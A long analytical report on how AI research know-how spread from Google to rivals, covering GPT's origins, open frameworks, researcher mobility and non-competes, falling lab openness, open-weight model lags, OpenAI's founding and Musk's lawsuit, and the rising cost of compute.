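OpenAI released its first GPT model on 11 June 2018, a year after the Transformer paper. In *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018), OpenAI called the method "a combination of two existing ideas", the Transformer and training a network on ordinary text before adapting it to particular tasks. Researchers at Google and elsewhere had already tried the second idea. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues wrote in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that their model "largely follows the original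 transformer work". They trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books. Google borrowed in turn when, four months after GPT's release, it released BERT, a Transformer that also learned from plain text first.

Ilya Sutskever wrote the GPT paper with three colleagues, so OpenAI had a former Google researcher as well as Google's Transformer paper. But he had left Google 18 months before the Transformer appeared, and the details that OpenAI borrowed had all been published, so Google's paper would probably have been enough without him.

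### Free software

Anyone who learns a method from a paper still has to write the program. Alex Krizhevsky had to write his own GPU code for AlexNet, but software frameworks later did much of this work automatically.

The most tedious part is working out how to adjust each weight. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and predicts w × x. If w is 3, x is 2 and the right answer is 5, the prediction is 6 and the squared error is 1. Calculus gives the slope of the squared error as 2x(wx − 5), which is 4 here. Because the slope is positive, the program should lower w. A real network has millions of weights in several kinds of layer. A researcher who invented a new kind of layer used to have to derive its slopes by hand and program them. A framework derives the slopes automatically and runs the calculation on a GPU.

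| Framework | Released | Developer | What it automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theano | By 2010 | University of Montreal | Deriving the slopes from a formula and turning it into GPU code |
| Caffe | 2013 | Yangqing Jia, Berkeley | Building an image network from a description in a text file; users could also download trained networks |
| TensorFlow | November 2015 | Google | Running the same network on different hardware, from phones to data centres |
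| PyTorch | Early 2017 | Facebook | Deriving the slopes while an ordinary Python program runs, which makes new designs easier to try and to debug |

Universities had made good free frameworks, such as Theano and Caffe, before Google and Facebook released theirs. If Google had kept TensorFlow private, rivals would have gone without a better tool, but they could still have used the university frameworks.

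Google said in 2015 that it hoped researchers would exchange ideas faster through working code than through papers alone. Releasing TensorFlow also served Google's own interests, because new employees would arrive already knowing its tools, outsiders would find and fix bugs, and Google could quickly try out a university's latest idea if the code ran on TensorFlow. Google later rented its TPU chips to customers who used the framework. Facebook had similar reasons for giving PyTorch away, and it lost no sales by doing so because it made its money from advertising.

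Google held back part of TensorFlow at first. The version it released in November 2015 ran on only one machine, and users had to wait until April 2016 for one that could divide training among several. Google never gave away its data centres or most of its data.

OpenAI wrote the code for its first GPT model in Google's TensorFlow and made Facebook's PyTorch its standard framework in 2020. Two of the early hirers therefore supplied basic tools to a lab that later overtook them in language models. But OpenAI still had to learn in other ways which network to train and what to do when a training run went wrong.

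### People

Researchers who move can take knowledge of that kind with them. When Google trained PaLM, a large language model, the model's error suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions. Google reported in 2022 that its engineers dealt with each jump by going back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps earlier and skipping the next few hundred batches of data. That remedy is now public, but someone who had worked on the run would also know what the engineers tried first and how long they waited before deciding that the model would not recover by itself.

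Knowing which experiments failed can be just as valuable, and labs seldom publish their failures. If a lab has spent $1 million on each of 20 ideas that did not work, a researcher who remembers them and moves to a rival could save it up to $20 million. It is hard to know how often this happens, because neither the researcher nor the new employer has reason to disclose it.

Researchers who changed jobs also spread ideas that were not yet well known. Dario Amodei brought to OpenAI what he had noticed about larger networks while at Baidu. The eight researchers who wrote the Transformer paper had all left Google by the end of 2023, but by then the paper had been public for six years.

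### Why the firms allowed it

Firms that had paid millions for researchers let them publish partly because the researchers insisted. Scientists build their reputations on papers, and many saw publishing as part of the job. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) quotes Yann LeCun telling Elon Musk in 2024 that research counts as science only if it is published in enough detail for others to reproduce it. A firm that demanded secrecy in 2013 would have had trouble hiring LeCun.

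Publishing also kept firms in touch with university research, from which they still had much to learn. Houssard compared papers and code from universities, companies and mixed teams, and found that the mixed teams had the most success with both. That may be because companies choose the best academics to work with, but even then they would have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

California law made it hard for firms to stop people from leaving for rivals. With a few exceptions, it voids non-compete clauses, which forbid someone to join or start a competing business for a time. One exception covers people who sell their own company, so Google could in principle have asked for a non-compete when it bought DNNresearch. Whether or not it did, Sutskever helped found OpenAI less than three years later.

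DeepMind's staff in Britain have less freedom to join rivals. English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect interests such as confidential information. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, while still paying them. Nando de Freitas, one of DeepMind's 2014 recruits from Oxford, had by then moved to Microsoft. He wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

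A year-long British non-compete can make much of what a researcher knows out of date, because the field changes quickly. It cannot permanently stop researchers from founding companies, and David Silver and several others from DeepMind have done so.

California employers can still sue over stolen trade secrets. In September 2025 Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting when former xAI employees took confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the suit in February 2026 and a revised version on 15 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin thought continuing would be "futile",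 so she dismissed the case with prejudice, which means xAI cannot file it again.

Taking files is still risky despite the ruling. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's sister company, shares worth about $245 million to settle a suit over documents an engineer had downloaded before leaving. But a company is fairly safe hiring a rival's researcher who brings only skill and memory, which make up most unwritten knowledge.

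### The labs stop explaining

OpenAI had once promised to be open, but its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, hardware and amount of compute. The company cited competition and safety. In February 2023, Jeff Dean told Google's researchers that they could share work only after Google had turned it into a product, according to the Washington Post. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

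These changes came soon after ChatGPT showed how much money language models could make. Google lost little by publishing the Transformer when it was mainly a better way to translate, but by 2023 a similar paper could have helped a competitor take customers from Google's search engine.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) measured the decline in openness. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 and made it fully open for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open code as withheld code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. The figures cover models that Epoch AI judged important, so they may not hold for the many smaller models that researchers release.

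Scores for openness have fallen too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, such as where their training data came from. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and a different set of companies. But Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, and some companies stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

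In response, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is trying to persuade academics to publish more open research, according to The Information. Academics can study many questions without a frontier model, but they cannot publish what OpenAI or Google has learned from training one.

### What downloadable models reveal

Developers that release weights now give rivals some of the know-how that Google's papers used to provide. Anyone who downloads a model can see how many layers it has and how they fit together, and can measure how much compute it needs to answer a question. Some developers also explain how they trained their models. DeepSeek described how it used reinforcement learning to teach its R1 model to reason, while OpenAI was keeping its own method secret.

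Weights reveal much less about the data and the failed attempts. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full recipe for the training data. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of 30 points out of 100, although all three had released weights. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI.

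Companies can also stop releasing weights whenever they like. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as models that customers can use only through the developer's service. Other companies have started releasing theirs, including Amazon, which released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

### How long does a lead last?

Several groups have measured how long downloadable models take to match closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag from the first day a closed model had scored as high on a combined index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best downloadable model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American downloadable model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

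| What was compared | Date | Lag of downloadable models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General ability | December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka |

Open-weight models lag further behind in some skills. Barry put the lag in hacking and computer security at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute put it at four to seven months.

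These figures measure how soon others match a result, not exactly how fast know-how spreads. A lab could match a score by discovering the method for itself or by training its model on a competitor's answers, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. For the question of control, though, the delay matters more than the route. Raschka found that DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, without publishing the method. Secrecy gave OpenAI a lead of about four months, which is less than the year it had taken to build GPT from a paper that fully explained its method.

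The true lag is probably longer than the measured one, because closed labs may reach a score with private models well before they release anything. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests.

### Does this rule out lock-in?

The spread of know-how is strong evidence against the view that early hiring locked in control of frontier AI, at least for the years up to about 2022. Google invented the Transformer with researchers it had spent years hiring, and OpenAI, a much smaller lab, built on it within 12 months. Google could have slowed OpenAI down by keeping the design secret, but probably not for long, since researchers in Montreal had already published the work on attention and Facebook was close behind in translation.

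The case is weaker now that the labs publish less. Google DeepMind delays papers by six months and uses one-year non-competes. Both last longer than the typical lag of three or four months, so they can protect a method for most of the time it gives Google an advantage. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep secrets too, so if secrecy locks in any lead, it helps the current leaders, whether or not they hired early. It doesn't help Baidu and Meta, which hired early but have no lead to protect.

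A lead of a few months could also become more valuable if models improve faster. On Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as downloadable models can. If the doubling time halved and the lead stayed the same, they could complete tasks three times as long. So far, though, downloadable models have improved faster on this measure, doubling every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued.

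## Was OpenAI a counterweight to Google, and did it remain one?

OpenAI's founders set it up to stop Google from controlling AI, and Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 was a major reason they did so. Yet OpenAI built on Google's Transformer paper within a year of its publication.

### The sale of DeepMind

Google, Facebook and Elon Musk all wanted DeepMind, and Musk already owned a small part of it. He had met its co-founder Demis Hassabis in 2012, and Hassabis had warned him that machines might one day surpass people and get rid of them. Musk soon invested $5 million, mainly to keep an eye on the company, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), by his biographer Walter Isaacson. A few weeks after Hassabis's warning, Musk described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder. *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of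 Hassabis, suggests that this may have prompted Google to buy DeepMind, the deal Musk most regretted.

When Musk heard late in 2013 that Google was planning to buy DeepMind, he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money to stop the purchase. On an hour-long call, Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. Their bid never reached DeepMind's board, according to Business Insider India. Facebook offered more than Google, Fortune (2026) reports, but Hassabis turned it down because he had concluded that Mark Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

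Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind but not the price, and the reported figures differ. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) cites the news site Re/code's figure of $400 million. Business Insider India gives $500 million, and The Spectator Australia gives $650 million, of which Hassabis received $136 million. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing pounds with dollars, because £400 million was worth about $660 million at the time. Hassabis's share would be about a fifth of the highest price or a third of the lowest. A fifth seems more likely for one of three founders in a company with several outside investors, so the price was probably nearer $650 million.

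DeepMind's founders sold to Google even though they could have had more money from Facebook. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which also draws on Mallaby, reports that Hassabis expected the contest to depend on who could keep paying for it. Google had the cash, and Page also agreed to a safety council with Musk as a member, though it met only once. If Hassabis was right about money, any competitor to Google would eventually need a rich backer too.

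### "Someone other than Google"

Musk began holding dinners to discuss how to counter Google, and in May 2015 he raised the dangers of AI with President Obama. That month Sam Altman of Y Combinator emailed Musk to say he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", staffed from the top 50 or so researchers, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would be paid like people at a successful start-up.

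A month later Altman suggested starting with seven to ten people. Another five people would govern the lab: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. These five would decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what would be good for the world. Musk replied "Agree on all". That board was never formed, but the plan shows that the founders were comfortable putting a very small group in charge if they considered its members the right people.

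An early draft of the launch announcement apparently mentioned $100 million. Musk proposed $1 billion instead, so that the lab would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. At the launch in December, backers including Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services pledged more than $1 billion over a long period, according to a report by the journalist Steven Levy quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open AI*. Musk eventually gave $38 million. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer pressed him on whether he had backed away from his commitment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

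DeepMind apparently took the new lab seriously. On launch day, Altman heard about "massive counteroffers" from DeepMind, which he told Musk were meant "to try to kill it". He also said DeepMind's people had been cornering recruits at the NIPS conference. Altman did not say who had told him, and the emails do not show how many offers DeepMind made. Ilya Sutskever committed to OpenAI that day. Musk later testified that Page never spoke to him again after he recruited Sutskever, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

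Musk probably distrusted Page before Google bought DeepMind, and the sale gave him a reason to fund an alternative. He told the court that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Isaacson places that quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, before Musk learned of the sale. Musk had a legal interest in presenting OpenAI as a charity with a clear purpose, but his private emails from the time fit his testimony. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. The sale's influence on Altman is less clear, because he wrote 16 months after it and mentioned only Google.

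### Would many AIs be safer than one?

Musk and Altman argued publicly that the safest future would have many AIs in many hands. If one AI were far more powerful than the rest, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or was misused. Altman compared their approach to how people deal with criminals, in that most humans are good and together they can contain the few who are not. Isaacson reports that Musk wanted something like Linux, the free operating system that no one person or company controls.

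Suppose one person in 100 wants to use AI to do harm. If everyone has an equally good system, 99 people can defend against each attacker. That works if defending is about as easy as attacking, but not if one attacker can do more damage than 99 people can prevent, as might be true of a biological weapon. It also fails if people run the same program on very unequal computers.

Within a week of OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to its openness in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests and so would win any fair race. Alexander argued that the best hope was for the most able researchers to side with Dr. Good and get far enough ahead to be careful. If they published everything they learned, Dr. Amoral could download it and finish first.

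Alexander's argument assumes that a powerful AI will be hard to control, which makes testing very important. It also assumes a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of an animal to far beyond humans in perhaps a month, leaving no time to correct mistakes. He accepted that openness made more sense if progress was slow and control was easy, but doubted that a monopoly would be so terrible in that case. Governments can break up companies, and Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft despite its hold on personal computers. An AI could defeat a government before anyone noticed only if there was a hard takeoff, and then giving everyone a copy would not help.

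This leaves out an intermediate case, closer to what has happened since, in which a few companies gain power over many years and governments respond slowly. Progress has been fast, but several labs have stayed within months of one another, which gives some support to the founders' expectation of many similar systems. It does not show whether the most capable future systems will be safe to distribute.

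On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance sent Alexander's essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied the same morning, agreeing that openness would be dangerous if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He argued that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

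OpenAI had been public for three weeks, so commercial pressure was not the only cause of its later secrecy, though it surely added to it. Greg Brockman gave much the same answer to a Wired fact-checker that March, so the founders did not entirely hide their view. But Sutskever's answer removed the main safeguard in the original theory. If a lab keeps its science to itself, outsiders lack equally strong AIs to restrain it and have to rely on its good intentions and on competition from other labs.

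Some critics thought competition was the problem. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that DeepMind became more dangerous once it had a credible rival, because it had less time to be careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more moderate. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), he judged the short-term effects of openness mostly good and favoured openness about safety methods and goals. But he warned, in a passage that O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) quotes, that sharing code and science could tighten the race so much that a lab could not win it while taking precautions.

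The computer scientist Bill Hibbard defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), arguing that the first human-level AI would need computing on a large scale. If he was right, a careless person could not download the plans and run them at home, which weakens Alexander's objection. The same point also weakens Musk and Altman's theory, since free software cannot give everyone an equal AI if only a few organisations have the machines to run it.

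### The cost of keeping up

OpenAI's leaders did not at first think that computing power would decide the contest. In February 2016 Sutskever ranked top people above large clusters, though he added that computers might also be too slow and that nobody could tell whether they were. That September Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. OpenAI would also have to help choose and test Microsoft's tools and "evangelize" for its cloud service. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Within days Microsoft dropped the promotional duties and agreed that either side could leave at any time.

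By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about how much large computing clusters mattered. He told Musk that a big cluster used to let a company run many experiments at once but could not make one large experiment go much faster, so Google's machines had given it only a modest advantage over a university lab. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, which could then be up to 100 times bigger without taking longer. He said the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger.

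He had seen this in OpenAI's work on Dota 2, a video game in which its program was learning to beat professionals. In a July email he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's lab 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would still have left Google with 20 times as many. His figures for competitors were guesses, and the same email contained some poor forecasts, such as that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. But even if his figures were off by a factor of two or three, OpenAI was still far behind.

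Sutskever still thought that AI lacked several key ideas, but he now expected researchers to find them if they had fast enough hardware, much as physicists make discoveries once they have a large enough particle accelerator. Within two years of its launch as a counterweight to Google, OpenAI was hoping to get far ahead of everyone else. Sutskever wanted it to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras.

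The sums under discussion rose quickly, as the emails and reports of the trial show.

| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | $1 billion over many years, up from $100 million | The pledge for OpenAI's launch |
| September 2016 | $10 million, for computing with a list price of $60 million | Three years of Microsoft's cloud |
| July 2017 | Up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs | 5,000 GPUs for the next year |
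| July 2017 | Less than $10 billion | All the hardware needed to build human-level AI, in Sutskever's estimate |
| August 2017 | $200 million to $1 billion | First fundraising for a proposed company |
| December 2018 | "Billions per year" | Musk's view of what it would take to compete with Google |
| 2019–2023 | $13 billion | Microsoft's investments |

Donations might have paid for the early items in this table. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever believed that OpenAI could raise hundreds of millions of dollars with a determined effort, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. Holden Karnofsky, whose grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million that year, disliked the idea of a for-profit company. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he may have offered more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and Altman mentioned a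 figure of $100 million. At $13 billion a year, roughly what a leading lab spent by the mid-2020s, $100 million would have lasted about three days.

### Who would be in charge?

Musk and the others agreed in the summer of 2017 that OpenAI needed a company that could take investment, but they could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive with 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected the board to grow to about 16 people and his share of the votes to fall to a quarter. OpenAI (2024) published its side of the dispute while Musk was suing it, and chose which messages to include, but many of the same emails also came out through the court case.

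Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. Musk had said he did not want that control, but they thought he had shown in the negotiations how much control mattered to him. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they saw no sense in building a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive was so important to him.

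Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with the nonprofit. For a while, everyone agreed to keep the nonprofit.

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Musk's car company, Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading deep learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy then argued that compute would be necessary for AGI and might be sufficient, since anyone could quickly copy an algorithm from a published paper. He warned that OpenAI might be helping Google for free by publishing its research without being able to compete. As one better alternative, he suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could fund it from car sales.

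Karpathy worked for Tesla, so he was not neutral, but he had a point about copying, as Google showed later that year with BERT. He was wrong that Tesla was the only realistic source of money on Google's scale. OpenAI's staff did not want to work for Tesla, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

That December, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at zero "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI's resources had changed dramatically by the time it overtook Google in language models, so its later success is consistent with his estimate.

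### Microsoft's money

OpenAI briefly considered raising money by selling a cryptocurrency. Some of its safety staff had concerns, and Musk thought the sale would destroy the lab's credibility. By March 2018 Altman was working on another plan, in which four or five large companies would invest and could get back at most 50 times what they put in.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company on these lines, controlled by its nonprofit. Returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI later told Musk that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. This was a serious attempt to raise capital without giving investors control. But investors would lose nothing to a cap that high unless the company became enormously valuable, and the board would find it hard to cancel their shares while the company needed to raise another few billion dollars.

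Altman told Musk in December 2018 that he was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. OpenAI had been a Google cloud customer even though it was set up to oppose Google. Microsoft then invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, about 340 times what Musk had donated. The largest deal, for $10 billion in 2023, gave Microsoft a larger stake and access to OpenAI's technology, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

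Musk complained that year, in a post quoted by Fortune (2023), that he had meant OpenAI to be an open-source "counterweight to Google" and that it had become a closed company "effectively controlled by Microsoft". "Controlled" was too strong, because Microsoft did not choose OpenAI's directors, who removed Altman that November without its approval. But Microsoft helped Altman return within days, so its influence was considerable.

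OpenAI's 2025 restructuring replaced capped returns with ordinary shares and left the nonprofit with a stake that OpenAI's lawyers valued at roughly $200 billion in 2026. That makes the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world, but nearly all of its wealth depends on the commercial success of the company it is supposed to restrain.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, arguing that they had taken his donations for a charity and turned the charity into a business that enriched them. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

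On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk had three years to sue. He said he had not realised anything was wrong until Microsoft's $10 billion deal emerged in late 2022. But OpenAI had sent him its announcement of the capped-profit company before publishing it in 2019, and he asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

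The verdict left OpenAI's structure in place but did not settle whether the restructuring was legitimate. The jury answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026). It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors or whether Musk's gifts had come with binding conditions. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that the gifts came with no binding conditions and that the lab had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

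Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was warning about the dangers of a for-profit AI company while building one. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged on the stand that xAI was for-profit.

### Another centre of power

Altman wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first, and by that standard OpenAI has done well. It released ChatGPT before Google had a comparable public product, and Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, in response. Google has since recovered. OpenAI began a "code red" effort to keep up with Google's Gemini models, which were taking users from ChatGPT by early 2026. Each company now has to respond to the other, so OpenAI is still a counterweight to Google in the market.

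OpenAI also led to more labs. Anthropic's founders met or worked together there, and Musk started xAI in 2023 partly because he resented being left out of the lab he had helped to fund. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading labs used in December 2025 give a rough measure of how much OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reduce concentration. Economists express concentration as the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. That number is 4.5 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and 1.9 for Google DeepMind and Meta alone.

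The second figure exaggerates OpenAI's effect, since other labs would have used some of those chips if OpenAI had never existed. The five count as independent in the first figure, although Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies chips to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, concentration among labs did fall, as the number of large labs went from about two to four or five.

Control of frontier AI spread from Google to only a handful of other organisations, which is far from what OpenAI's founders promised. Musk and Altman spoke of AI as an extension of individual people's will, in the hands of almost everyone. More than a billion people can now use a leading model, but they cannot inspect or change the most capable ones, and they have no say in what the labs train next. Competition gives them cheaper and better products, but not control. OpenAI also strengthened Microsoft, which bought a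 large stake in a leading lab.

### Without the DeepMind sale

If Google had not bought DeepMind, Facebook might have. Musk would probably have objected to that too, since Zuckerberg later called fears like his "hysterical". Google would still have had Google Brain, Geoffrey Hinton and Sutskever, so Altman would still have had reason to want an alternative. Altman already had a research organisation attached to Y Combinator, and in the surviving emails he was the one who made the proposal to Musk.

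OpenAI's founding seems less likely if DeepMind had stayed independent or Musk's bid for it had succeeded. Musk could have put his money into DeepMind and treated it as the counterweight to Google. DeepMind would then have faced the same rising costs as OpenAI and might have ended up with a deal like OpenAI's with Microsoft.

Musk would have been hard to replace in 2015. He promised to cover any shortfall in the pledge, helped recruit Sutskever, and by his own account was the only founder who could get Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the phone. He did this in large part because he feared DeepMind under Google's ownership. If Google had not bought DeepMind, the same people would probably have had a less than even chance of founding a nonprofit lab that year.

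A well-funded competitor to Google by 2026 was much more likely. Google was publishing its methods, and Microsoft and Amazon had money and data centres but weak models, so both had reason to back an outside lab. Mistral and DeepSeek were not reactions to the DeepMind sale, but they started after ChatGPT had shown what language models could do. Without OpenAI, a competitor might have appeared a few years later and would probably have been an ordinary company from the start. Anthropic would probably not exist in anything like its present form.

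## Would the cost of compute have concentrated AI anyway?

The cost of compute would probably have concentrated AI anyway. Training costs rose so fast that few universities could have stayed near the frontier much beyond 2020, even if all the early hires had remained in academia. But high costs do not explain which organisations came to lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic started with far less money and far fewer machines than Google.

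### How labs learned to buy progress

A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's performance to its size, its data and its training compute. A language model's "loss" is a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute (C) rose:

loss = k × C^(−0.05)

Here k is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11 per cent improvement. The next 11 per cent takes another tenfold increase, so progress is expensive. It is also predictable, so a lab can train several small models for a few hundred thousand dollars, draw a curve through their results and estimate how well a $100 million model will do before paying for it.

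Someone who funded AI research in 2015 was mostly betting that talented people would have good ideas. By 2020 an investor could also buy more chips and expect a better model. This predictability makes it easier to decide whether to invest, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economics paper on competition in AI.

The curve predicts loss, but a lower loss may give customers a valuable new skill or hardly any visible change. Labs can also waste compute by training too large a model on too little text. In 2022 DeepMind used the same compute as for an earlier model to train one a quarter the size on about four times as much text, and the smaller model did better.

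Researchers still had to discover that scaling worked. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published by OpenAI in 2020, plotted how language models improved with scale. Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish all worked on the paper and later helped to found Anthropic. But researchers at Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, so somebody else would probably have found that spending more on compute produced better models without the OpenAI team.

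### What a frontier model cost

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed history of training costs. It covers 41 models, chosen from a database of 796 notable ones, that came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and ranked in the top ten for training compute at the time. For each model, it estimates the hours of chip time and the price of the chips.

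Because chips are still useful after a training run, the researchers counted only the value the chips lost during training, plus electricity. They assumed that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value a year as better ones appear. This amortised cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent range of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew at almost the same rate but were about twice as high on average.

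GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had an amortised training cost of $40 million, but buying its hardware would have cost $800 million. A lab that has to own its machines needs the larger sum, while one that can rent them for a few months needs closer to $40 million, or perhaps twice that at public cloud prices. Both figures rely on outsiders' estimates of what OpenAI used and exclude the data centre building and the cost of acquiring data.

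Projecting the same growth rates back from GPT-4 gives a cost of about $1 million for a leading training run at the start of 2019, and about $17 million for its hardware. A rich university might have managed that once, but not every year while the cost more than doubled annually. A government could have kept paying for much longer. With a national AI laboratory, very few organizations would still have controlled frontier AI, but they would have been public.

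This argument assumes that costs would have risen anyway. They rose partly because profitable companies chose to spend more, and a field made up of universities might have spent less. But once researchers knew about scaling laws, anyone who could raise more money than the others had a good chance of getting ahead, so the whole field would have found it hard to limit its spending for long.

### How well did the trend predict 2026?

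If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the largest training run at the start of 2027, 3.8 years after GPT-4's release, would cost $40 million × 2.4^3.8, or about $1.1 billion. The range for the growth rate gives about $560 million to $2.3 billion. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, quotes a faster rate from Epoch AI, 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would give $4.7 billion.

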